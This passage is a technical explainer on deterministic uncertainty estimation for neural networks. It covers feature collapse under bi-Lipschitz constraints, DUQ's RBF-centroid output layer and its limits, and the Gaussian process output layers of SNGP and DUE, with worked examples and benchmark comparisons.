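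The most basic obstacle is that the proof assumes a block's output has as many dimensions as its input, while the image network in DUE reduces 3,072 pixel values to 640 features. Smith and colleagues prove that no map from a space to one with fewer dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz. Such a map would have a continuous inverse, so the larger space would be a continuous copy of part of the smaller one, which a classical theorem of topology rules out. Liu and colleagues therefore added the assumption of equal dimensions in the 2022 version of their 2020 paper.

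A second argument shows how to find the collapsed inputs. At any image, at most 640 independent directions change the features noticeably over a small step, which leaves at least 2,432 flat directions that don't. The image moves a small step of length $\varepsilon$ in one of these, the flat directions are recomputed, and it continues in roughly the same direction until it has moved a total distance $C$. Each step changes the features by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, and there are $C/\varepsilon$ steps, so the total change is proportional to $C\varepsilon$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ can therefore make the total change in the features arbitrarily small, while the image still moves the full distance.

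The theorem concerns the space of all possible inputs, most of which look like random noise. It does not establish whether distances between natural images are preserved, and the 2020 SNGP paper cites earlier work in which distances were approximately preserved after a large reduction in dimensions.

### What survives downsampling

Smith and colleagues tried to explain why the constrained networks work well despite all this. Their explanation separates an image's low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness, from its high frequencies, which carry fine texture and sharp edges.

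Image networks shrink their feature maps, the grids of numbers that pass from layer to layer, mostly with strided convolutions. A strided convolution is equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by discarding pixels, for example every second row and column. Patterns too fine for the remaining pixels become indistinguishable from coarser ones, but filtering them out beforehand keeps the low frequencies intact. A network that halves the resolution twice can therefore preserve the lowest quarter of the frequency range. Whether low-frequency differences survive up to that point depends on the residual blocks.

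Smith and colleagues prove that they do, under two conditions. The correction $g$ must have a constant below 1, and the difference between the two images must be concentrated in the low frequencies wherever a ReLU acts on it. Apart from a constant shift, convolutions and batch normalization can't move content between frequencies, so the ReLU is the only difficulty. It sets some pixels to zero, which spreads each frequency over the others. If the low band holds more of the difference than any other band of the same width, this spreading can't increase the low band's share. The correction's low-frequency part then stays smaller than the original difference and can't cancel it.

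They tested both the condition on the images and the conclusion on small residual networks. On FashionMNIST, the difference was concentrated in the low frequencies in 86% of cases for the images themselves, but only in 18–54% of cases inside the network. The conclusion held far more often:

| Spectral norm bound | Cases where the correction was smaller than the low-frequency difference, by block |
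|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 100% in all four |
| 3 | 98%, 100%, 100%, 100% |
| 6 | 95%, 92%, 100%, 100% |
| none | 100%, 86%, 100%, 100% |

These results support spectral normalization less strongly than they first appear to. The conclusion held in many cases where the theorem's condition failed, so the theorem can't explain those cases. It also held in most cases without normalization. The test checks only whether the correction is smaller than the difference, so a correction that cancels 99% of the difference passes. Networks with bounds above 1 violated the conclusion early in training but mostly satisfied it later, and Smith and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this change.

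They also searched for collapsed images directly. Starting from a real image, their algorithm picks a random direction, removes the part that would change the distance to the original features, takes a small step and repeats. In ordinary networks, it found images far from the original with nearly the same features, even when the search was limited to low-frequency changes. Filtering out high frequencies after every block made the low-frequency search fail, but accuracy fell sharply and high-frequency changes still produced collapse. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that an OOD image will be kept apart from a training image in feature space if the two differ mainly in fine texture.

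### Invertible networks and vision transformers

An invertible network loses no information, because its input can be reconstructed from its features. Two different inputs can't have identical features, but they can have very similar ones, for example if the network multiplies every input by 0.0001. Some invertible architectures, such as a stack of residual blocks with $a$ below 1 and no downsampling, satisfy the full bi-Lipschitz condition.

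Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried an invertible feature extractor in DUQ. It worked well on the two moons dataset, but on larger inputs they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates. It also needs a lot of memory, because an invertible network never reduces the number of dimensions. They concluded that reducing the dimensions is an important part of why image classifiers work, but doing so loses the guarantee that different inputs get different features.

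Transformers, the networks behind most current language models and many image models, also consist of residual blocks, so the proof could in principle apply to them, but researchers have constrained only small parts of them. For BERT, a pre-trained language model, the 2020 SNGP paper applied a bound of 0.95 to a single layer after the transformer blocks. The paper argued that BERT already preserved distances between sentences after pre-training, and that constraining the rest of the network might make its predictions worse.

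Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header*, take a similar approach with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They keep a pre-trained network as the feature extractor and replace its output layer with two new layers whose weights are random variables. Spectral normalization divides the mean and the spread of these weights by the same estimate, which limits each layer's stretch to about 1. They call the model bi-Lipschitz-constrained but state that the new layers enforce only the upper limit. For the lower limit, they assume that pre-training has prevented collapse.

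The new layers have no residual connection, so the proof doesn't cover them. They also reduce the features to between four and eight class scores, which can't preserve all distances, by Smith and colleagues' theorem. The model is also used for a different purpose, finding wrongly labelled training images, and computing its uncertainty takes 50 runs with different sampled weights.

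## Distance to class centroids: DUQ

DUQ gives an input the label of the nearest class centroid, for example "cat". The confidence in that label is high when the input is close to the centroid and close to zero when the input is far from every centroid.

### From features to a score

Van Amersfoort and colleagues used an 18-layer residual network with 512 features for CIFAR-10. DUQ's output layer processes these features in three steps:

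1. For each class $c$, multiply the feature vector $f(x)$ by a learned weight matrix $W_c$. The result is a list of $n$ numbers, also 512 in this network.
2. Take the mean squared difference between this list and the centroid $e_c$.
3. Convert the difference to a kernel value between 0 and 1:

$$K_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\frac{1}{n}\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The kernel value is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance. Here $\sigma$ is the kernel's length scale. Both image experiments used $\sigma = 0.1$, which makes the denominator 0.02:

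| Mean squared distance | Exponent | Kernel value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | −0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.05 | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | −5 | 0.007 |

DUQ predicts the class with the largest kernel value and uses that value as the confidence. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) defines the uncertainty as 1 minus this value. Unlike softmax probabilities, the kernel values don't have to sum to one, so they can all be close to zero, which in effect assigns the input to none of the classes.

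The separate matrices let each class ignore different features. Cats come in many colours, so a single matrix for all classes would have to ignore colour to bring every cat close to one centroid. With its own matrix, the cat class can ignore colour while other classes still use it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues expect this to reduce feature collapse. However, an unfamiliar image that differs from cats only in features that the cat matrix ignores still gets the same kernel value as a cat.

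### Two old training problems

DUQ's output layer comes from radial basis function (RBF) networks, which were popular in the 1990s. *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Khanna, Ling and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic RBF network as one that measures an input's distance to a set of centroids and combines the kernel values in a linear layer. Researchers usually found the centroids by clustering the training inputs, set each centroid's width from its distances to the points in its cluster, and fitted the linear layer by regression.

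In 1998, LeCun and colleagues used kernel distances as the output of a convolutional network. Researchers soon preferred the softmax because the centroids were unstable and the gradients became too small to train with. Van Amersfoort and colleagues solved the gradient problem with a different loss and stabilized the centroids with a moving average.

The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With $y_c = 1$ for the correct class and 0 for the others, it is the sum of one binary cross-entropy per class:

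$$L = -\sum_c \big[\, y_c \log K_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-K_c) \,\big]$$

For the correct class, the logarithm cancels the exponential, so the term $-\log K_c$ is the mean squared distance divided by $2\sigma^2$. At $\sigma = 0.1$, its slope with respect to this distance is 50 everywhere. A squared error on the kernel value, $(1-K_c)^2$, would have a slope of about a billionth at a mean squared distance of 0.5, so training would hardly move an image that started far from its centroid.

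For every other class, the term $-\log(1-K_c)$ pushes the image away from the centroid. The term is about 3.0 at a kernel value of 0.95 and less than 0.1 at 0.08, so the push weakens as the image gets farther from a wrong centroid. It never stops, though, and van Amersfoort and colleagues found that the centroids kept moving apart, which they prevented with a penalty on large weights. DUQ's full training loss also includes the gradient penalty described earlier.

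Gradient descent doesn't train the centroids themselves. After each batch of training images, DUQ updates a running count $N_c$ and a running sum $m_c$ for each class, and divides one by the other:

$$N_c \leftarrow \gamma N_c + (1-\gamma)\, b_c, \qquad m_c \leftarrow \gamma\, m_c + (1-\gamma)\sum_i W_c f(x_i), \qquad e_c = \frac{m_c}{N_c}$$

Here $b_c$ is the number of images of class $c$ in the batch, and the sum runs over those images. The momentum $\gamma$ is usually between 0.99 and 0.999.

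Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and, for one coordinate of one class, the running count is 10 and the running sum is 5, so the centroid is at 0.5. The next batch has 20 images of the class, whose values average 0.8 and sum to 16. The new count is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 20 = 10.1, and the new sum is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 16 = 5.11. The centroid moves to 5.11/10.1, or about 0.506, which is 2% of the way to the batch average. If the batch had no images of the class, the count and the sum would both shrink by 1% and the centroid would not move.

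Van Amersfoort and colleagues took this update from van den Oord and colleagues' 2017 work on networks that represent data with a fixed set of codes. They state that the update leads to the centroids that minimize the loss when the network's weights are held constant. This is exactly true only for the part of the loss that pulls images towards their own centroid, because an average minimizes the total squared distance to its own points. The part that pushes other classes away also depends on the centroid, but the average does not include it.

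With these changes, and without the gradient penalty, DUQ was about as accurate as a softmax network. Both reached 92.4% on FashionMNIST. On CIFAR-10, DUQ reached 94.2% and the softmax network reached 94.1%.

### The original results

On two moons, DUQ was confident on the crescents and uncertain everywhere else, including the space between them. For the main experiments, van Amersfoort and colleagues used two pairs of image datasets. The first dataset in each pair is ID and the second is OOD:

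| Method | FashionMNIST against MNIST (AUROC) | CIFAR-10 against SVHN (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| DUQ | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.994 | 0.930 |

DUQ, the softmax network and the ensemble members all used the same small feature extractor, with three convolutional layers, for FashionMNIST. The OOD images went through the same preprocessing as the training images. Batch normalization used averages from the training data, because averages from a batch of only OOD images would have made the batch easy to recognize.

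DUQ beats the ensemble by a large margin on FashionMNIST. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble is ahead by 0.006, which is less than the variation between repeated runs of either method.

The likelihood ratio method of Ren and colleagues (2019) uses generative models, which learn the distribution of the images themselves. It beat DUQ clearly on FashionMNIST but by only 0.003 on CIFAR-10. Van Amersfoort and colleagues copied the method's results from the original paper, where the FashionMNIST model was much larger than DUQ's network. Such a generative model also doesn't indicate whether a classifier's prediction for a familiar image is reliable.

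The kernel values of the CIFAR-10 images and the house numbers still overlap. Most CIFAR-10 test images had values very close to 1, while the house numbers were spread evenly over the whole range. If the spread were exactly even, a threshold of 0.5 would miss half of the house numbers.

In another experiment, closer to practical use, Van Amersfoort and colleagues mixed the two test sets, rejected the most uncertain images, and measured accuracy on the rest, counting every prediction for an OOD image as wrong. DUQ did better than the ensemble on FashionMNIST and MNIST, even though the ensemble classified FashionMNIST more accurately, at 93.6%. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, DUQ and the ensemble performed about equally.

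### Results with stronger networks

DUQ's advantage over softmax shrank when researchers used larger feature extractors. In the later paper on DUE, van Amersfoort and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test with a 28-layer Wide ResNet, a residual network with more channels per layer. DUQ scored 0.940, one softmax network 0.932 and an ensemble of five 0.967. Mukhoti and colleagues compared DUQ with softmax entropy on four networks, averaging over 25 runs:

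| Network trained on CIFAR-10 | SVHN: softmax | SVHN: DUQ | CIFAR-100: softmax | CIFAR-100: DUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 0.944 | 0.937 | 0.894 | 0.859 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.889 | 0.839 |
| ResNet-110 | 0.931 | 0.940 | 0.887 | 0.862 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.940 | 0.947 | 0.876 | 0.874 |

On SVHN, each method did better on two of the four networks. On the near-OOD sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, DUQ did worse on all four, by as much as 0.05 on CIFAR-100. Its classification accuracy was also slightly lower in every case, for example 94.6% against 96.0% on the Wide ResNet.

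The original gain on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to depend on the network. A single softmax network scored 0.906 in the original test and at least 0.931 in all the later ones, so DUQ had little room for improvement on SVHN. The original paper didn't test near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

DUQ's score doesn't distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. Suppose a digit classifier's centroids for 3 and 8 have a mean squared distance of 0.2 between them, and both classes use the same weight matrix. A blurred digit halfway between the centroids differs from each by half as much in every coordinate as they differ from each other, so its mean squared distance to each is a quarter of 0.2, or 0.05. A picture of a shoe might also lie at 0.05 from the centroid for 3 but far from all the others, and it would then get the same score as the blurred digit.

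| Input | Kernel value for 3 | Kernel value for 8 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 3, at distance 0.001 from its centroid | 0.95 | almost 0 | 0.95 |
| Blurred digit, halfway between 3 and 8 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Shoe | 0.08 | almost 0 | 0.08 |

DUQ gives the blurred digit and the shoe the same confidence. Their second-largest kernel values differ, but DUQ doesn't use them. Mukhoti and colleagues note more generally that an ambiguous input between two centroids appears far from both because the kernel decays exponentially.

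Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe how training can reduce the problem. If many training images are ambiguous between two classes, the network can place the two centroids close together, so that an image between them is near both. In a test with two overlapping clusters of points, DUQ learned to give uncertain predictions in the overlap. But the researchers acknowledge that DUQ has no formal way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

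Even perfect training would not stop DUQ from confusing ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones. For images equally likely to be labelled 3 or 8, the loss is lowest when both kernel values are 0.5. This corresponds to a mean squared distance of 0.014 from each centroid, and an unfamiliar image at that distance from its nearest centroid also gets a kernel value of 0.5.

This matters in active learning, for example, where a model's uncertainty determines which unlabelled images people label next. Labelling ambiguous images does little to improve the model. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with a pool of 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Choosing images by DUQ's uncertainty led to a much less accurate classifier than choosing them by DDU's density.

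### Many classes and continuous targets

Each class's moving average gets fewer images per batch as the number of classes grows. A batch of 128 images has about 13 per class with ten classes, but only one or two with a hundred. A higher momentum averages over more images, but the network processed the older ones with different weights.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, could not get DUQ to converge on CIFAR-100 or in their experiments on semantic segmentation. They attributed the CIFAR-100 failure to the centroids, which became very noisy with a hundred classes and few images of each. Mukhoti and colleagues also could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100, but they attributed this to the loss, in which each image contributes one term that pulls it towards a centroid and 99 that push it away from the others.

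A large number of classes doesn't always prevent DUQ from training. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, the 2020 SNGP paper, reports a DUQ network that reached 78.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 79.8% for an ordinary network. It also tests DUQ on 150 kinds of chatbot request, with a pre-trained language model as the feature extractor. The architecture doesn't explain the difference from Mukhoti and colleagues' result, because they used the same Wide ResNet for CIFAR-100 as the SNGP paper.

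Even when training succeeded, DUQ didn't always detect OOD inputs better than softmax. The SNGP paper measures detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is again perfect but the result also depends on the share of OOD inputs. For the networks trained on CIFAR-100, with SVHN as the OOD data, DUQ scored 0.878 and softmax 0.882. On the chatbot requests, DUQ scored 0.806 and softmax 0.757, but an ensemble of ten models reached 0.862.

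Memory is another obstacle when there are many classes. With 512 features and centroids of the same length, each class needs a matrix of 262,144 numbers. That adds up to 2.6 million numbers for ten classes and 262 million for the thousand classes of ImageNet, which take about a gigabyte in the usual 32-bit format. Mucsányi and colleagues compared 19 uncertainty methods, and DUQ was the only one they left out of the ImageNet experiments, because of problems with memory and stability.

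DUQ also can't predict a continuous quantity, such as how much a patient will benefit from a treatment. Its loss requires a yes-or-no label for each class, and a continuous quantity has no classes and therefore no centroids. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give this as one reason for using a Gaussian process in DUE.

### Radial basis functions in several layers

DUQ puts a single RBF layer on top of an ordinary network. Khanna and colleagues object that the ordinary layers below it can still collapse features, and that the moving average is a heuristic. They replace the single layer with a stack of RBF layers and train all the centroids by gradient descent, using clustering only to set the starting values.

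Earlier attempts at deep RBF networks had different limitations. Some used a single RBF layer after an ordinary network, as DUQ does. Another applied a radial function to each unit separately, but it needed special starting values and had so many centroids that it quickly overfitted. A third stacked complete RBF layers and could be trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by gradient descent. Its designers didn't test it on OOD inputs, but Khanna and colleagues did and found that it had lost the ability to detect them.

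The cause was a shortcut the network learned in training. When an input is far from all the centroids in a layer, the kernel values are close to zero, and so is the layer's output vector. An OOD input should stay near zero and get low confidence for every class. Instead, the network placed centroids for all classes except one, let the remaining class map to zero, and put a centroid at zero in a later layer. This classified the training data correctly, but OOD inputs also mapped to zero and got high confidence for the remaining class.

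Khanna and colleagues prevented this with what they call a depression mechanism. Each layer passes on a number $d$ that records how close the input has been to the centroids so far:

$$d_\ell = \max_c s_{c,\ell} \times \min(1.05\, d_{\ell-1},\, 1), \qquad d_0 = 1$$

Here $s_{c,\ell}$ is the kernel value for centroid $c$ in layer $\ell$. The next layer multiplies all its kernel values by $\min(1.05\, d_\ell, 1)$. If the largest kernel value in the first of four layers is 0.05, the final confidence can't exceed about 0.06, even if the input lands exactly on a centroid in every later layer. The factor 1.05 cancels small shortfalls from 1, so earlier layers don't reduce the final confidence of an input whose largest kernel value is 0.97 in each layer.

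This did not work on its own either, because the network learned centroids so wide that every input was close to them. Khanna and colleagues therefore also scaled down the kernel values of centroids that had become wider during training.

The stacked network avoids DUQ's memory problem. Its last layer stores one centroid of 100 numbers per class and no separate matrix for each class, so a thousand classes need only 100,000 numbers. Trained on all thousand ImageNet classes with features from a frozen DINOv2, Meta's general-purpose image network, it reached 78.6% accuracy, against 77.9% for an ordinary output layer. On CIFAR-100 it reached 85.3%, below the ordinary layer's 87.6%.

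These experiments used fixed features because the stacked network is hard to train directly on images. It has no convolutions, and the depression mechanism multiplies numbers below 1 in every layer, so gradients vanish as the network gets deeper. A four-layer version trained on MNIST pixels scored an AUROC of 0.95 against FashionMNIST. The design also doesn't address continuous targets. Its confidence is still the largest kernel value, so, like DUQ, it can fail to distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones.

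On fixed features from DINOv2 and OpenAI's CLIP, the stacked network detected OOD inputs better than softmax confidence in all 16 of Khanna and colleagues' comparisons. With ImageNet classes and DINOv2 features, its near-OOD AUROC was 0.788, against 0.678 for softmax confidence. A simpler method without RBF layers beat the stacked network in 14 of the 16 comparisons. It uses a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from a class centroid relative to how much the features vary in each direction.

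## Gaussian process output layers: SNGP and DUE

Unlike DUQ, a Gaussian process output layer can predict a continuous quantity as well as a class, and it gives a variance with each prediction. An exact Gaussian process requires too much computation for large datasets, so SNGP and DUE each use an approximation. The approximation determines how closely the variance follows distance from the training data.

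### A distribution over functions

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite list of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The distribution before any data arrives is called the prior. It usually has mean 0 and variance 1 at every input, and a kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. With the radial kernel described earlier, $k(x, x') = \exp(-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2/2)$, the function has almost the same value at nearby inputs and unrelated values at distant ones.

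Training data narrows the prior down to functions that fit. Suppose a single noise-free observation shows that the function has the value 2 at input 0. If two normal variables have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance $k$, then learning that one of them equals $y$ gives the other a mean of $ky$ and a variance of $1 - k^2$. The prediction at other inputs is therefore:

| Distance from the training input | Kernel value | Predicted mean | Variance |
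|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

At a distance of 3, the observation has almost no influence, so the prediction is close to the prior. A classifier uses one such function per class and feeds their values into a softmax.

With $N$ training points, the single kernel value becomes an $N \times N$ matrix of similarities between all pairs of training points. An exact prediction requires inverting this matrix, which takes a number of operations proportional to $N^3$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries and the inversion takes on the order of $10^{14}$ operations. A network that is still learning would have to repeat the inversion whenever its features changed. In classification, the exact solution also has no formula, because class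 labels don't follow a normal distribution.

### How SNGP computes a variance

SNGP replaces the kernel with a fixed list of $D$ random cosines. For a feature vector $h$, cosine number $j$ is

$$\phi_j(h) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(w_j^\top h + b_j).$$

Before training, SNGP draws each entry of $w_j$ from a standard normal distribution and each shift $b_j$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$. These values then stay fixed.

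The inner product of two such lists, $\phi(h)^\top\phi(h')$, is approximately the radial kernel. Averaging $2\cos(a+b)\cos(a'+b)$ over all shifts $b$ gives $\cos(a-a')$, where $a-a' = w_j^\top(h-h')$ is a normal random number whose standard deviation equals the distance between $h$ and $h'$. The average cosine of such a number is $\exp(-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/2)$, which is the kernel. With 1,024 cosines, as *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* uses for images, the typical error for two distant inputs is about 0.03.

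The score for class $k$ is a weighted sum of the cosines, $\phi(h)^\top\beta_k$. As in a normal network, gradient descent trains the weights $\beta_k$ together with the feature extractor, using the cross-entropy loss.

The variance comes from a Laplace approximation. This treats the uncertainty about the weights as a normal distribution centred on their trained values and takes its spread from the curvature of the loss. Where the loss rises steeply, the data determines the weights well and the spread is small. The inverse of the covariance, called the precision matrix, is

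$$\Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top,$$

where $\phi_i$ holds the cosines of training input $i$ and $p_{ik}$ is the probability the model gives it for class $k$. SNGP accumulates this sum batch by batch during the last epoch and inverts the matrix once at the end. Strictly, the feature extractor should stay fixed during that epoch, but Liu and colleagues found that letting it train made no significant difference. The matrix has $D$ rows instead of $N$, and building it takes about $ND^2$ operations. For CIFAR-10 this is some 2,400 times fewer than $N^3$.

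For a new input, the variance is $v = \phi^\top\Sigma_k\phi$. Liu and colleagues then shrink the class scores before the softmax, a step they call the mean-field approximation:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score}}{\sqrt{1 + (\pi/8)\,v}}$$

Suppose one of ten classes has a score of 8 and the others have 0:

| Variance | Rescaled top score | Probability of the top class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 0.997 |
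| 1 | 6.78 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

When all classes share one variance, the rescaling changes the confidence but not the predicted class. A variance of 1, the maximum under the standard prior, barely lowers the confidence, so the method needs a larger prior variance to have much effect. In the 2020 experiments, the precision matrix started from 0.001 times the identity matrix, which corresponds to a prior variance of 1,000. Liu and colleagues instead tune the overall size of the variance on a small set of held-out ID images.

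The 2020 implementation also applies layer normalization, which shifts and rescales each feature vector to a standard mean and spread, discarding its overall length. The output layer therefore cannot distinguish a training image from an input whose features are twice that image's, even though the feature extractor gave them different features.

### Confident training points count for less

The factor $p(1-p)$ gives training points less weight in the precision when the model is more confident about them. The weight falls from 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.0099 at 0.99.

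The effect on the variance is easiest to see if all 1,000 points have the same features as the test input, so that its distance to the data is zero:

| Probability at the training points | Precision added | Variance, starting from 1 | Variance, starting from 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training points | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.092 | 0.10 |
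| 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.99999 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 91 |

The variance depends on confidence as well as distance. Two inputs can be equally close to the same number of training points and still have variances that differ by a factor of more than 20. The input among ambiguous points, where the softmax is least certain, has the lower variance.

This follows from the cross-entropy loss. Once an image has a probability of 0.99 for its correct class, raising the class score further hardly changes the loss, so the image provides little information about whether the score should be 5 or 10. A Laplace approximation to an exact Gaussian process classifier has the same weights, so the random cosines are not the cause. In regression with squared error, every point has equal weight and the variance depends only on where the inputs lie.

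This matters in practice because modern networks are so confident. At the median confidence of 0.99999 mentioned earlier for CIFAR-10, 1,000 identical training images would lower a starting variance of 1 by only 1%. The starting precision of 0.001 restores much of the contrast, since the variance is then 91 on the data and 1,000 far away.

Neither version of SNGP ranks images by this variance in its main detection tests. The 2020 paper uses the Dempster–Shafer score, $K/(K + \sum_k e^{s_k})$, where $s_k$ are the class scores. It is 0.5 when all class scores are zero and close to 0 when any of them is large. In the other version, Liu and colleagues use the largest softmax probability. The 2020 paper found, in plots of two-dimensional data, that uncertainty computed from probabilities followed the decision boundary more closely than the variance did.

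### DUE's inducing points

DUE keeps the original kernel and reduces the number of points instead. It summarizes the training set with $m$ inducing points, which are locations in feature space, and learns a distribution over the function's value at each one. Predictions depend only on an input's similarities to these points, so the matrix to invert has $m$ rows. On CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues used ten inducing points.

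Training proceeds as follows:

1. Pass 1,000 random training images through the feature extractor.
2. Group their features into $m$ clusters with k-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning points to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. The centres become the initial inducing points.
3. Set the kernel's length scale to the average distance between pairs of these features.
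4. Train the feature extractor, the inducing points, the distribution over their values and the kernel settings together by gradient descent.

The training objective is a lower bound on the probability of the labels under the model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_i \mid f(x_i))\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(u)\,\Vert\,p(u)\big)$$

Here $u$ holds the function values at the inducing points, $p(u)$ is their prior, and $q(u)$ is a learned normal distribution. The sum rewards fitting the labels, and the KL term penalizes differences between $q(u)$ and the prior. Methods that learn an approximate distribution by optimizing such a bound are called variational.

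If a single inducing point has learned variance $S$ and similarity $k$ to the test input, the variance at the test input is $1 - k^2(1-S)$. For $S = 0.05$ and a length scale of 1, this variance is 0.05 at the inducing point, 0.65 at a distance of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3. More training data can reduce $S$, but a distant input has $k$ close to 0, so its variance stays close to the prior value of 1.

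To classify an image, DUE draws 32 samples of the class scores from their distributions, applies the softmax to each and averages the results. It uses the entropy of this average as its uncertainty. The feature extractor runs only once for all 32 samples.

DUE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.56% with 10 inducing points and 95.49% with 1,000, which is not a significant difference. Ten points are probably enough because a trained network gathers each class into a cluster. Ten points also give DUE an average of one per class, which makes it more like DUQ than its mathematics suggests.

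### Why the objective pulls features together

The combination of a trained feature extractor and a Gaussian process, known as deep kernel learning, is older than DUE. Earlier versions classified accurately but gave poor uncertainty estimates, which van Amersfoort and colleagues blame on the pressure towards collapse described earlier. It comes from the training objective. For an exact Gaussian process with targets $y$, the log probability of the training data is, up to a constant,

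$$-\frac{y^\top A^{-1}y}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{N}{2}\log\sigma^2 - \frac{1}{2}\log|A|.$$

$A$ is the matrix of similarities plus a small noise term, and $\sigma^2$ is the kernel's overall scale. The first term measures fit. Setting the objective's derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives $\sigma^2 = y^\top A^{-1}y/N$, and the fit term then equals $-N/2$ whatever the features are. Further improvement must come from the other terms, and merging features lowers the log determinant.

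Which features merge depends on the targets. For two noise-free training points with similarity $s$ and targets of 1 or −1, inserting the best $\sigma^2$ reduces the objective to a constant plus or minus

$$\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+s}{1-s}.$$

The sign is positive for equal targets and negative for opposite ones. The expression is 0.55 at a similarity of 0.5, 1.47 at 0.9 and 3.80 at 0.999. Training can therefore keep improving the objective by moving inputs with the same target closer together, while merging inputs with opposite targets worsens it. OOD inputs don't appear in the formula, but they collapse as a side effect when the network learns to ignore every direction in which members of a class differ.

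The proof assumes normally distributed noise, as in regression, so it only suggests what happens with class labels. It also concerns the exact Gaussian process, but Van Amersfoort and colleagues extend the argument to DUE because the variational bound approaches the exact value with enough inducing points.

Earlier methods also made design choices that may have worsened collapse or made training harder. GPDNN, on which DUE builds, reduced the features to 25 dimensions. SV-DKL placed its inducing points on a grid and used batches of 5,000 examples. Both first trained the network with an ordinary output layer. DUE trains from scratch, applies the Gaussian process directly to all 640 features, and uses spectral normalization with residual connections to resist collapse. Without these constraints, the older methods were much worse at detecting house numbers as out-of-distribution.

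### Does SNGP's variance vanish with more data?

SNGP uses a fixed number of cosines, so it is a linear model with a fixed number of weights. Van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that enough data determines all the weights, and the variance then shrinks to zero even where there is no data. They demonstrate this with one-dimensional regression on two clusters of inputs with a gap between them. SNGP's uncertainty in the gap is wide with 1,000 training points, but with 1,000,000 points from the same clusters it is as narrow there as on the data. DUE's uncertainty in the gap is about the same in both cases.

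The shrinkage happens because training points contribute a little precision in directions that they hardly occupy. Suppose a distant test input lies in a direction that accounts for one part in 100,000 of the training inputs' squared cosine features. The share of the prior variance that remains is:

| Task and starting precision | 1,000 points | 1,000,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with noise variance 1, starting from 1 | 99% | 9% |
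| Classification at a probability of 0.99, starting from 1 | 100% | 91% |
| Classification at a probability of 0.99, starting from 0.001 | 91% | 1% |

The variance shrinks about a hundred times more slowly when the classifier is confident, because each point counts for 0.0099 instead of 1. The problem is therefore smaller for a classifier than in the regression example with the same prior. But the low starting value that restores the contrast on confident training data also makes the variance shrink much sooner. With the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and a starting value of 0.001, about 17% of the prior variance would remain in this direction.

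How much this matters depends on how the variance is used. Once the data outweighs the starting value in every direction, doubling the data halves all the variances and leaves their order unchanged, so a detector that ranks inputs by variance would keep the same AUROC. The predicted probabilities would get worse, because rescaling the class scores has almost no effect when the variance is close to zero.

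Liu and colleagues reused the two-cluster example to compare both approximations with an exact Gaussian process. Away from the data, the random cosines gave high variance and a mean close to zero, with some periodic ripples. The variational model's mean did not return to zero in the gap or at the outer ends, and it depended on where the inducing points were. Liu and colleagues say newer variational methods may fix this, and they do not claim to show that random cosines are better. Their comparison does not answer the objection about what happens as the dataset grows.

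The closest evidence from a large classification task is SNGP's result on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. SNGP's calibration error on ordinary test images was 0.013, compared with 0.032 for a softmax network, so the layer was still useful at that size. The test covered only familiar classes, so it does not show whether the variance remained high for unfamiliar ones.

### SNGP's results on images

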